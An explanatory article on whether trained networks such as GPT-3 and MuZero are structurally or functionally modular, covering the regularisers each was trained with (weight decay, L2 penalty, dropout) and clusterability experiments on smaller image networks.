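# Are large trained models such as GPT-3 and MuZero modular without modularity techniques?

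## What does it mean to call a trained network modular?

A neural network is modular if it divides into parts that do separate jobs, or into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Engineers sometimes build such divisions on purpose, but it is less clear whether they also appear when a developer trains a large network only to do its task well. GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, and MuZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2019. Nobody appears to have measured modularity directly in either of them, so most of the evidence comes from other networks, and the answer depends heavily on how well that evidence applies to these two.

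### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small, similar steps called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs one number. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. A weight is the strength of one connection, so a weight close to zero is hardly a connection. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, each layer passes its outputs to the next, and the last one gives the answer.

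A very small network can show this. It receives two numbers, x and y, and a switch s. When the switch is 0 it should add the numbers, and when the switch is 1 it should subtract y from x. Two neurons are enough:

- adder = x + y − 100s, or zero if that is negative
- subtractor = x − y + 100s − 100, or zero if that is negative

The output is the sum of the two. For x = 7 and y = 3 with the switch at 0, the adder gives 10 and the subtractor gives 0, so the answer is 10. With the switch at 1 the adder falls to 0, the subtractor gives 4, and the answer is 4. (This works as long as neither number is negative, x is at least as large as y and their sum stays below 100.)

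Anyone can write those weights by hand, but nobody can do so for a network with billions of them, so such networks are trained instead. The weights start out random. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats these steps many times.

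An ordinary loss depends only on the network's answers, so a tangled network that gives the right outputs scores as well as a neat one. However, developers often add a regulariser to training to stop the network from fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Regularisers matter a good deal for the question of modularity.

GPT-3 is a transformer, the layered architecture behind most later language models. It has about 175 billion learned parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games in separate training runs, and DeepMind did not program the rules into it. Its networks predict what will follow from a move and how good the resulting position is, and a search procedure uses those predictions to look ahead.

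### Division by connections and division by job

Structural modularity is the division of a network by its weights. A common score for it, written Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share that chance would put there if someone rewired the network at random while leaving each neuron its number of connections. Take two modules of equal size in which every neuron connects to every other neuron of its own module, and let p be the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. The share of connections inside modules is then 1/(1 + p), and chance would give one half. The difference is

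Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Q is 0 when every cross-connection is present and 0.5 when there are none, which is the highest value that two equal modules can reach. Nearly every connection in a trained network has some strength, so researchers add up strengths instead of counting connections.

Functional modularity means that different neurons matter for different tasks. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or replacing the activity of chosen neurons and seeing what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists insist on a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence because the impaired ability may just be the harder one.

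The adding and subtracting network is functionally modular by this test, because it can still subtract without the adder and add without the subtractor. But it is not structurally modular. Each neuron has connections of strength 1 to x, y and the output, and a connection of strength 100 to the switch. The two connections to the switch are the heaviest in the network, so a method that looks for weak connections to cut will put the adder and the subtractor in the same group.

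*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) illustrates the opposite case with a slightly larger network, built from two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were even or both odd, and the other digit if one was even and the other odd. The task suits division of labour, because each half can identify its own digit and needs to know only whether the other digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

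Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. In one, they passed each half's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze the trained network, and retrained only the last step after the bottleneck, once to identify the half's own digit and once to identify the other half's digit. A specialised half should do well on its own digit and badly on the other. At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to roughly 18 per cent of the possible connections between the halves, they found little or no specialisation by any of the three measures. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained.

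Béna and Goodman returned to the set-up with smaller halves of 25 neurons in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), and again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. Specialisation grew when neurons and cross-connections were scarce and when each half had its own input. It shrank when the two digits tended to be the same, since knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. These are toy networks, and the experimenters imposed the two halves instead of finding them in a network trained without that constraint. But the result shows that a fairly high structural score does not establish that the parts do different jobs. Some researchers therefore report structural and functional scores separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, computes Q for a recurrent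 network (one that feeds its own activity back in at the next time step) once from the weights and once from correlations in activity.

A network's functions can also be separable without corresponding to single neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs a + b and another outputs a − b, where a serves one task and b serves another. Removing either neuron damages both tasks, so ablating single neurons would reveal no modules. But half the sum of the two outputs is a, and half their difference is b.

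Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this situation in real networks. They trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks that have no computation in common. In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, removing sets of single neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Removing combinations of neurons, which they found by rotating the coordinates, gave 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation gave 0.47. In networks that use softplus instead, removing sets of single neurons was enough to give 0.59.

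Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their evidence is weaker because they tested whether each set of combinations picked out sentences with similar grammar or meaning, but did not remove anything to see what the model lost. Still, finding that no neurons specialise does not rule out that the network divides its work in some other way.

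### Modules by design and modules from training

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of modularity by how they come about. Architectural modularity is built in by the designer. The paper's examples include a language model with a separate memory attached, and systems for answering questions about pictures that have separate modules for vision, language and reasoning. Emergent modularity arises during training, from the data and the objective.

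Mahowald and colleagues' interest in modularity comes from the human brain. People with global aphasia lose nearly all language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and navigate complicated social situations, so language and much of thought must depend on separate machinery. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model which uses language as people do will need a comparable split. This is an argument by analogy, and they allow that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way. Fluent text from GPT-3 or strong play from MuZero therefore cannot settle whether either is modular, and finding out requires examining the networks' internals.

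Their category of emergent modularity is also wider than the one at issue here, because it includes designs that encourage specialisation, such as a mixture of experts, in which each token goes to only a few of many sub-networks. A developer who chooses such a design to get specialised parts is using a modularity technique, meaning a change to the architecture, loss, starting weights or routing of data made to produce modules. From here on, "emergent modularity" means only modularity that appears without any such technique.

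### Where the question comes from

The question about GPT-3 and MuZero arose on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Modularity matters there mainly because people hope to understand what AI systems compute. According to the forum's topic page, *Modularity*, the more modular a system is, the better the chance of describing its workings in high-level terms. If a network's parts do separate jobs, researchers can study them one at a time.

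The post that prompted the exchange, *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, carries its thesis in its title. Its author, who labels it "exploratory", argues that the standard tools against overfitting work because they make networks modular, and that modular networks cope better with new data. The definition of modularity in the post is purely structural: groups of neurons that connect strongly with each other and more weakly to the rest. The author then lists things that make a network modular:

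- dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training
- pruning, which removes the least important weights
- L1 and L2 regularisation, which add a penalty to the loss for large weights (the L2 penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights)
- switching back and forth between related goals during training
- an explicit charge for connections between neurons

A footnote adds one more cause, training itself: trained networks are more modular than the random ones they started as.

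In the comments, a reader asked whether large models like MuZero or GPT-3 were trained with techniques of this kind, or whether adding them might produce even more capable models. The author checked both papers. The GPT-3 paper did not mention dropout but did mention decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and which the author took to be a penalty on connections. The MuZero paper reported L2 regularisation and no dropout. The author thought, intuitively, that dropout helps most with smaller models and datasets, and suspected that GPT-3 is "pretty modular" even without any of the listed techniques.

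That last remark is hard to reconcile with the rest. L2 regularisation is on the author's list, and weight decay is closely related to it; the reply notes that the two are equivalent under the simplest form of gradient descent, but not under Adam, a widely used variant. If weight decay counts as one of the tricks, then GPT-3 was trained with one of them, and any modules inside it might be the result of the decay. If it doesn't count, the guess about GPT-3 has to assume that training alone produces modules, and the post supports that only with its footnote. MuZero is a clearer case because it used a technique on the list. The author offered no measurements of either model, so "suspect" was a suitably tentative word for the guess.

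"Modularity technique" can mean a technique intended to make a network modular or one that has that effect. Developers routinely use L2 penalties and weight decay to limit overfitting and keep training stable, not to produce modules. A model trained with weight decay therefore has had no modularity technique applied to it in the first sense, but it may have in the second.

The reader's question combines three others. The first is what was added to the training of GPT-3 and MuZero, which their papers can largely answer. The second is how those additions affect a network's modules, which takes experiments, ideally ones that train the same network with and without them. The third is what training does without any of these additions, which is the only sense in which a network could be modular with no help at all. Whether more modularity would make models more capable, as the reader hopes, is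 a separate question, because a network could become more modular without getting better at its task.

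## Which regularisers did GPT-3 and MuZero use?

The two papers confirm the LessWrong post's claim that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with weight decay and DeepMind trained MuZero with an L2 penalty. Neither company reports using dropout, although for GPT-3 this is weaker evidence that it wasn't used than it seems. So neither model is an example of training without regularisation.

### What the two papers report

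Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They used the Adam optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) with a weight decay of 0.1 to provide "a small amount of regularization", citing the paper by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter that introduced decoupled weight decay. They also sampled text without replacement to limit overfitting, so a model did not train on a passage again until it had been through the rest of that dataset.

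For MuZero, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, put the regulariser directly into the loss:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error + c‖θ‖²

The three errors are in the network's predictions of the points it will score, how well the game will go, and which move the search procedure will prefer. DeepMind added them up over the current position and five moves ahead. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's parameters and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. DeepMind trained MuZero's several connected networks together on this one loss, so the penalty applies equally to the weights of every network.

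Schrittwieser and colleagues do not give the value of c in the paper, and refer readers to their pseudocode for any missing settings. A copy of the pseudocode posted by a GitHub user (ipsec, *MuZero pseudocode*) sets the strength of the penalty to 0.0001. The penalty function there returns half the sum of squares, so c in the formula above would be 0.00005. The optimiser is gradient descent with momentum, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.

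In 2021, DeepMind researchers retrained MuZero on Atari games with Adam and decoupled weight decay, so this later version used the same kind of regulariser as GPT-3. Its median score rose considerably, but the researchers had also changed the network's layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the optimiser or the decay. A network called "MuZero" today may follow either the original or the 2021 training recipe, so it helps to check which before studying one.

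### Did either model use dropout?

It is unclear whether Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with dropout. They do not mention it where they describe the model's architecture, data and training, which suggests that they did not use it. But they also say that GPT-3 has the same model and architecture as its predecessor GPT-2, apart from a change to the attention layers. GPT-2 used dropout at a rate of 0.1, so GPT-3 may have used it too.

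Attempts to reproduce GPT-3 do not settle whether it used dropout. *OPT* (2022) describes a family of open models with up to 175 billion parameters and settings that largely follow GPT-3's. OPT used a weight decay of 0.1, as GPT-3 did, and dropout of 0.1 everywhere except on the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens). *D4* (2023) used OPT's settings without dropout, and noted that this was perhaps its only departure from them. OPT shows that developers were still using dropout in a model of this size and design two years after GPT-3, so GPT-3's scale alone can't rule it out, but OPT's settings are not evidence of what OpenAI did.

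GPT-3 probably had no dropout. Brown and colleagues describe weight decay as regularisation, and if they reported one regulariser, they would probably have reported any others. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), on DeepMind's Gato, has a paragraph on regularisation that lists a weight decay of 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of skipping each sub-layer during training. The GPT-3 paper has no such list, so only OpenAI could confirm that the model had no dropout.

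The evidence against dropout is stronger for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues never use the word "dropout" in the paper, even though they describe the network block by block, including its filter sizes. The pseudocode doesn't contain dropout either, but this adds very little evidence because dropout happens inside a network, and the pseudocode's network is an empty placeholder.

### How an L2 penalty differs from decoupled weight decay

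The LessWrong author noted that the two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam. A little algebra shows why, and how much the difference matters for GPT-3 and MuZero.

Let w be one weight, g the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that weight, η the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) and λ the strength of the regulariser. Plain gradient descent without any regulariser makes the update

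w ← w − ηg.

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight. The slope of that term is λw, so the gradient becomes g + λw and the update becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

Decoupled weight decay takes the ordinary gradient step, −ηg, and separately shrinks the weight by the fraction ηλ, without adding a penalty to the loss. The new weight is also (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, so under plain gradient descent this method is equivalent to L2 regularisation.

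Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they come apart under Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. The square root of v is therefore the typical size of the gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is

w ← w − ηm/√v.

The division evens out the steps, so a weight whose gradients are always small still moves at a reasonable pace. But an L2 penalty is part of the loss, so Adam divides its gradient as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the two versions in roughly this form:

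L2 penalty: w ← w − η(m + λw)/√v

Decoupled decay: w ← w − ηm/√v − ηλw

In one step, the L2 penalty shrinks a weight by ηλw/√v, which depends on the weight's gradients through v. Decoupled decay shrinks it by ηλw, regardless of its gradients. The table shows how much each method shrinks a weight of 1 in one step when the learning rate η and the strength λ are both 0.001.

| Typical size of the gradient | L2 penalty under Adam | Decoupled decay |
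|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

Under the L2 penalty, the weight with small gradients shrinks a hundred times faster than the weight with large ones. The difference is extreme for a weight that has no effect on the ordinary loss, because its only gradient comes from the penalty, λw. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, which is also λw, and gets 1. The weight therefore shrinks by the full learning rate of 0.001 at each step, however weak the penalty is. It gets close to zero after about a thousand steps, whereas decoupled decay would shrink it by only 0.1 per cent in the same time.

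This matters for modularity because an L2 penalty under Adam quickly removes connections that have little effect on the loss and mostly keeps those that have a large effect. Decoupled decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, which does not by itself make a network more or less modular, because the connections between groups shrink in the same proportion as the connections within them. It can change the network's structure only in combination with the gradient of the loss, which builds the useful weights back up while the others keep shrinking.

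Neither GPT-3 nor the original MuZero combined an L2 penalty with an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately. GPT-3 used such an optimiser, Adam, but with decoupled weight decay. MuZero used an L2 penalty with momentum, which amplifies the penalty by the same factor for every weight. In both models, the regulariser therefore shrank all the weights it covered at the same relative rate, so the difference in name between "weight decay" and "L2 regularisation" hardly matters for comparing them.

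How much the choice between decoupled decay and an L2 penalty matters seems to depend on the task. Loshchilov and Hutter trained image classifiers with Adam and found that test error was about 15 per cent lower, in relative terms, with decoupled decay than with an L2 penalty. They trained for between 100 and 1,800 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which is long enough for the networks to overfit.

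*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) reports different results for a language model. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text and found that an L2 penalty and decoupled decay had the same effect on its loss. Weight decay lowered the training loss, and the training loss determined the loss on held-out text regardless of the amount of decay. Decay was therefore helping the model to learn rather than preventing overfitting, since less overfitting would have meant a smaller gap between the two losses.

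If the same is true of GPT-3, its weight decay did little to regularise the model in the usual sense. That would be a problem for the LessWrong post's thesis about modularity and generalisation. Weight decay may still affect the network's structure, but its benefits in this experiment did not come from better generalisation.

### How strong was the shrinkage?

GPT-3's weight decay setting of 0.1 is a thousand times MuZero's 0.0001, but each must be multiplied by the model's learning rate before their strengths can be compared. In Loshchilov and Hutter's paper, the setting is itself the fraction that a weight loses at each step, whereas most software multiplies the setting by the learning rate first. GPT-3's 0.1 must also be multiplied by the learning rate, because a network that lost 10 per cent of every weight at every step could hardly learn anything.

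GPT-3's learning rate peaked at 0.00006, so a weight lost at most 0.000006 of its value to weight decay per step. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, or roughly 94,000 steps. MuZero trained for a million steps, and its pseudocode gives starting learning rates of 0.01 for Go, 0.05 for Atari and 0.1 for chess and shogi, which fall steadily during training. Its momentum of 0.9 makes the weight penalty about ten times as strong as it would be without momentum.

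These settings are enough to work out what would happen to an unused weight, meaning one that never receives any gradient from the ordinary loss.

| Network | Training steps | Largest fraction lost per step | Share of an unused weight left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about 94,000 | 0.000006 | at least 57% |
| MuZero, Go | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 18% |
| MuZero, Atari | 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | about 0.05% |
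| MuZero, chess and shogi | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | practically none |

The GPT-3 figure is calculated as if the learning rate stayed at its peak throughout training. Learning rates normally fall, so the true share is probably higher. The MuZero figures rely on the pseudocode, which may not match DeepMind's own code in every detail.

No real weight is completely unused, and noise in its gradients would also change it, but the contrast is still large. In the chess network, training lasted long enough for the penalty to wipe out any connection that the ordinary loss did not maintain. In GPT-3, a useless connection could keep more than half of its original strength. If shrinking weights makes a network modular, the effect should be considerably stronger in MuZero than in GPT-3, and stronger for chess than for Go. Several experiments have tested whether it does by training the same network with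 and without such a regulariser, though on smaller networks than these.

### Why developers stopped using dropout

Dropout keeps a network from relying too heavily on any one neuron. It became popular when networks typically trained on the same examples dozens or hundreds of times and could easily memorise them. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest language models typically train for no more than one epoch, because their developers run out of computing power before they run out of text. A model that sees each passage once has little chance to memorise it.

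Before GPT-3, *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed a form of dropout for language models whose rate is zero during the first epoch and rises only if training continues beyond it.

The single-epoch argument only partly fits GPT-3. Its training text came from five datasets, and Brown and colleagues deliberately drew more often on the ones they considered better. Training used less than half of each of the two largest, a filtered crawl of the web and a collection of books. But it made 3.4 passes through English Wikipedia, 2.9 through a set of linked web pages and 1.9 through a smaller collection of books. These three supplied about a third of the training text. Brown and colleagues knowingly accepted some overfitting in exchange for better text. The single-epoch argument is therefore a good reason to expect that they didn't use dropout, but a weaker one than it would be for a model trained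 without any repeated text.

Until recently, the case against dropout in single-epoch training rested mostly on practical experience. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested it directly in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and the 160-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token as GPT-3 does. They compared training without dropout, with dropout rates of up to 0.3, and with "early dropout", which is active only for the first 35 per cent of training.

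The models did better without dropout, both at predicting text and on tests of grammar, question answering and whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than using none. This is good evidence that omitting dropout doesn't hurt performance, at least at these sizes. The larger Pythia model has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but there is no obvious reason why a bigger model that reads each text once would need dropout more.

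Liu and colleagues also tried to edit individual facts in the trained models. An editing method that adjusts the weights using gradients worked better on models trained without dropout. Another method, which changes the model's internal activity instead of its weights, worked equally well with and without dropout. The first result fits the idea that dropout makes a model store each fact in a more scattered or redundant way, but there could be other explanations.

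Even if GPT-3 was trained with dropout after all, the dropout may not have made it more modular. The LessWrong post lists dropout among the things that make networks modular. But Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, compares it to the rule at some financial firms that everyone must take a holiday, so that the firm never depends too much on one person. On this view, dropout spreads knowledge across the network, which would make the network more robust but its parts less specialised, like the staff of such a firm.

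Some recent papers still support dropout. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) studied language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They confirmed that dropout helps when a model is overfitting a small dataset, and found signs that it may help a little even when there is more than enough data. They could not explain the second effect, because the explanation from earlier research did not hold for language models. *Don't Drop Dropout*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that state-of-the-art language models should be trained with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random instead of single neurons. The paper agrees that layer dropout has largely disappeared from current training recipes.

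### What developers use now

GPT-3's weight decay of 0.1 has become a default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it as the typical value for training large language models. *Nothing from Something* (2026), which trained models of GPT-2's size, lists it among its standard settings. It applies the decay to the weight matrices but not to the constants that neurons add to their sums or to the settings of the normalisation layers, which keep activity within a steady range. These exemptions matter little for structural modularity, since the weight matrices contain the connections between neurons.

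*SimpleGPT* (2026) reports training 8-billion-parameter models, based on the design of Meta's Llama 3, with a weight decay of 0.1 in some runs and 0.03 in others. The runs with the smaller decay had a learning rate ten times as high, so the decay shrank their weights about three times as fast at each step. You can tell little about the strength of the shrinkage from a published decay value unless you also know the learning rate.

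Researchers are also still studying how weight decay affects language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares otherwise similar models that were trained with different amounts of decay and then trained further on tasks such as reasoning and language understanding. Decay in the main phase of training helped the models learn these later tasks. Finding out whether decay makes large language models modular would require a similar experiment, in which the models differ only in decay.

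Dropout is still used when models see their data repeatedly. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), for instance, trained small models for several epochs on sentences generated from artificial grammars, with dropout of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.1 to discourage memorisation. Large models are usually trained with weight decay and no dropout. Most language models whose internals researchers can examine have therefore had weight decay throughout training, which may partly explain any modules found in them.

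## Can trained networks be divided into clusters by their weights?

Researchers can usually divide a trained network into clusters slightly better than chance would predict, but most of its connection weight still runs between the clusters. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers that are tiny compared with GPT-3. An L2 penalty, the regulariser DeepMind used for MuZero, made some of these networks easier to divide and others harder.

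### How to find clusters in a network

Most of the results come from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). Its method uses only a network's weights, not its activations or outputs. It treats the network as a graph, with each neuron as a point and each connection as a line. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight, so a weight of −3 counts the same as 3.

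They score a division of the graph with a quantity called the n-cut. For each cluster, they add up the weight of the connections that leave it and divide by the cluster's volume. The volume is the total connection weight at each of the cluster's neurons, so a connection inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all the clusters:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight leaving the cluster / volume of the cluster)

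Take a network with two inputs, A and C, and two outputs, B and D. It has three connections: A–B with weight 4, C–D with weight 4, and C–B with weight 1.

- **Clusters {A, B} and {C, D}.** Only C–B crosses, with weight 1. The connection weight is 4 at A and 5 at B, so the first cluster has a volume of 9, and so does the second. The n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9.
- **Clusters {A, C} and {B, D}.** All three connections cross, with a total weight of 9. Each volume is again 9, so the n-cut is 9/9 + 9/9 = 2.

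Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between clusters. This is about 11 per cent for the first division and 100 per cent for the second. The measure is approximate because a small cluster counts as much as a large one.

Four neurons can be divided in only a few ways, but a network with thousands of neurons has too many possible divisions to check. Filan and colleagues therefore use spectral clustering, which positions strongly connected neurons close together and then groups nearby neurons. The positions come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector assigns every neuron the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The second assigns 1 to A, 0.8 to B, −0.8 to C and −1 to D, which separates {A, B} from {C, D}.

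Filan and colleagues divide each network into 12 clusters, so they use 12 eigenvectors, which give each neuron 12 coordinates. The method is approximate and can miss the best division. They chose the number 12, but got similar results when they repeated some of the tests with 4, 7 and 10 clusters. With only 2 clusters, no network was easier to divide than expected by chance.

### Comparing a network with shuffled copies

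A network can have a low n-cut even if training has not organised it. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, even a random arrangement of them tends to fall into loosely connected pieces. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer at random, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. Relative clusterability is how much lower the real network's n-cut is than those of its shuffled copies.

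The small example has four possible connections, with weights 4, 4, 1 and 0 (for the missing connection A–D). These weights can be arranged in 12 ways. In four of them the two heavy connections share no neuron, and the best n-cut is 2/9, as in the original. In the other eight the heavy connections meet at one neuron, so no division can put them in different clusters, and the best n-cut is 1. The average over all 12 is about 0.74. The original is easier to divide than two thirds of its shuffled copies and as easy to divide as the rest.

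### What regularisers did to small networks

Filan and colleagues first tested perceptrons, networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. These had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. The researchers trained five networks with each regulariser, measured them, and then pruned 90 per cent of the weights while training continued. The table gives averages over the five networks.

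| Regulariser | Before pruning: network | Before pruning: shuffled copies | After pruning: network | After pruning: shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |

Before pruning, the networks in the first row had no regulariser. All five had a lower n-cut than every one of their 50 shuffled copies, so training alone produced some structural modularity. But the effect was small. An n-cut of 10.02 with 12 clusters means about 84 per cent of the weight crossed between clusters, compared with 85 to 87 per cent before training. With neurons assigned at random to 12 equal clusters, about 92 per cent would have crossed.

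Surprisingly, dropout more than doubled the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same study, says one might expect dropout to make a network less clusterable, because a neuron that can't rely on any single input should spread its weight over many. It describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which also fairly describes the unpruned networks in the table.

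The uneven sizes of the weights were enough to explain why the L2 penalty lowered the n-cut to 9.64. The shuffled copies had an even lower average, 9.39, so the trained arrangement of the weights was slightly less modular than a random one. The L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the weights, had the same effect more strongly. After pruning, the L2 networks were a little easier to divide than their shuffled copies, but the difference was smaller than for networks without a regulariser.

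The averages for the L2 penalty also depend on a reasonable decision by Filan and colleagues to leave out some of the networks that L2 training produced. These networks had an n-cut close to zero, apparently because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers thought that this did not reflect how clusterable most of the network was, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero.

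### Does an L2 penalty make networks more modular?

The LessWrong post lists L2 regularisation as one cause of modularity, but Filan and colleagues' experiments do not support this as a general rule. They also trained perceptrons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and on computing 512 polynomials from two numbers. In their convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they treated each channel (the output of one set of filters) as a neuron.

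The next table gives relative clusterability before pruning, which is the average n-cut of the shuffled copies minus the network's own n-cut. A positive number means the network was easier to divide than its shuffled copies.

| Network and task | No regulariser | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| Perceptron, clothes | 0.20 | −0.28 |
| Perceptron, polynomials | 0.38 | 1.75 |
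| Small convolutional network, digits | −0.01 | 2.20 |
| Small convolutional network, clothes | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| VGG, colour photographs | −4.37 | −6.44 |

The L2 penalty raised relative clusterability in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three. Its effect was especially large in the small convolutional networks, where neither dropout nor training alone had done much. But pruning reversed this effect. After pruning, the L2 network for digits had an n-cut of 10.75, compared with 9.76 for its shuffled copies. On the polynomials, the L2 networks were easier to divide, but their error on new examples was about three times as large.

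Filan and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 penalties "appear to have irregular effects on clusterability", so the L2 penalty DeepMind used to train MuZero does not show that MuZero is modular. MuZero is a convolutional network, like the networks whose clusterability the penalty increased most, but the penalty did not increase the clusterability of VGG, which is also convolutional.

Filan and colleagues also combined their L2 penalty with Adam, a combination that neither GPT-3 nor the original MuZero used. These results would therefore be weak evidence about either model even if they had all agreed.

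The post's claim about dropout is better supported. Dropout increased relative clusterability in the perceptrons trained on images of digits and clothes, but it made almost no difference in the small convolutional networks.

### Larger image networks

The VGG in the table is a version of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, which Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Without a regulariser, its n-cut was 8.19, while its shuffled copies averaged 3.82. So the trained network was much harder to divide than a random arrangement of its own weights, even though it classified about 88 per cent of new photographs correctly. It is the largest network they trained without a regulariser, and its result counts against the idea that training alone reliably makes larger networks modular.

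The result changed only when they combined dropout with pruning. The n-cut then fell to 6.34, against 7.98 for the shuffled copies, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than every copy. Adding an L2 penalty made little further difference. Dropout without pruning did not make the network easier to divide than its copies. Developers do not normally prune networks during training, as the researchers point out, so this result is weak evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

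They also measured six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Share of weight crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
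| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

Each of the six networks was easier to divide than at least 99 of its 100 copies. The statistical evidence is strong, but the differences are small, about 7 per cent for ResNet-18 and about 1 per cent for the last three networks.

The low n-cuts of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 mostly reflect their architecture, since their shuffled copies have nearly the same scores. Inception's designers built it from parallel branches, which already separate some of its channels. A very deep network is also easy to cut into blocks of consecutive layers, because the cuts only break the connections at the top and bottom of each block. These blocks are stages of one calculation and don't necessarily do separate jobs.

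Filan and colleagues had only one trained copy of each ImageNet network and did not control its training. The published recipes for VGG and ResNet include weight decay, so these networks cannot be used to test the effect of training without a regulariser. The results do suggest that larger networks trained in the usual way still have some relative clusterability.

### When do the clusters appear?

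Clusters might be a side effect of gradient descent, which changes the weights whether or not the network learns anything useful. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random noise, each with a random label. The networks never learned to predict the labels. Their n-cuts stayed at about 10.3, within the range for untrained networks, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Pruning lowered the n-cuts, but not below those of the shuffled copies.

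The researchers then cut the set to 3,000 noise images, few enough for the networks to memorise. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label, and after pruning, each was easier to divide than all of its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the copies. With dropout, the networks learned much less of the data, and only six of the ten were easier to divide than all of their copies.

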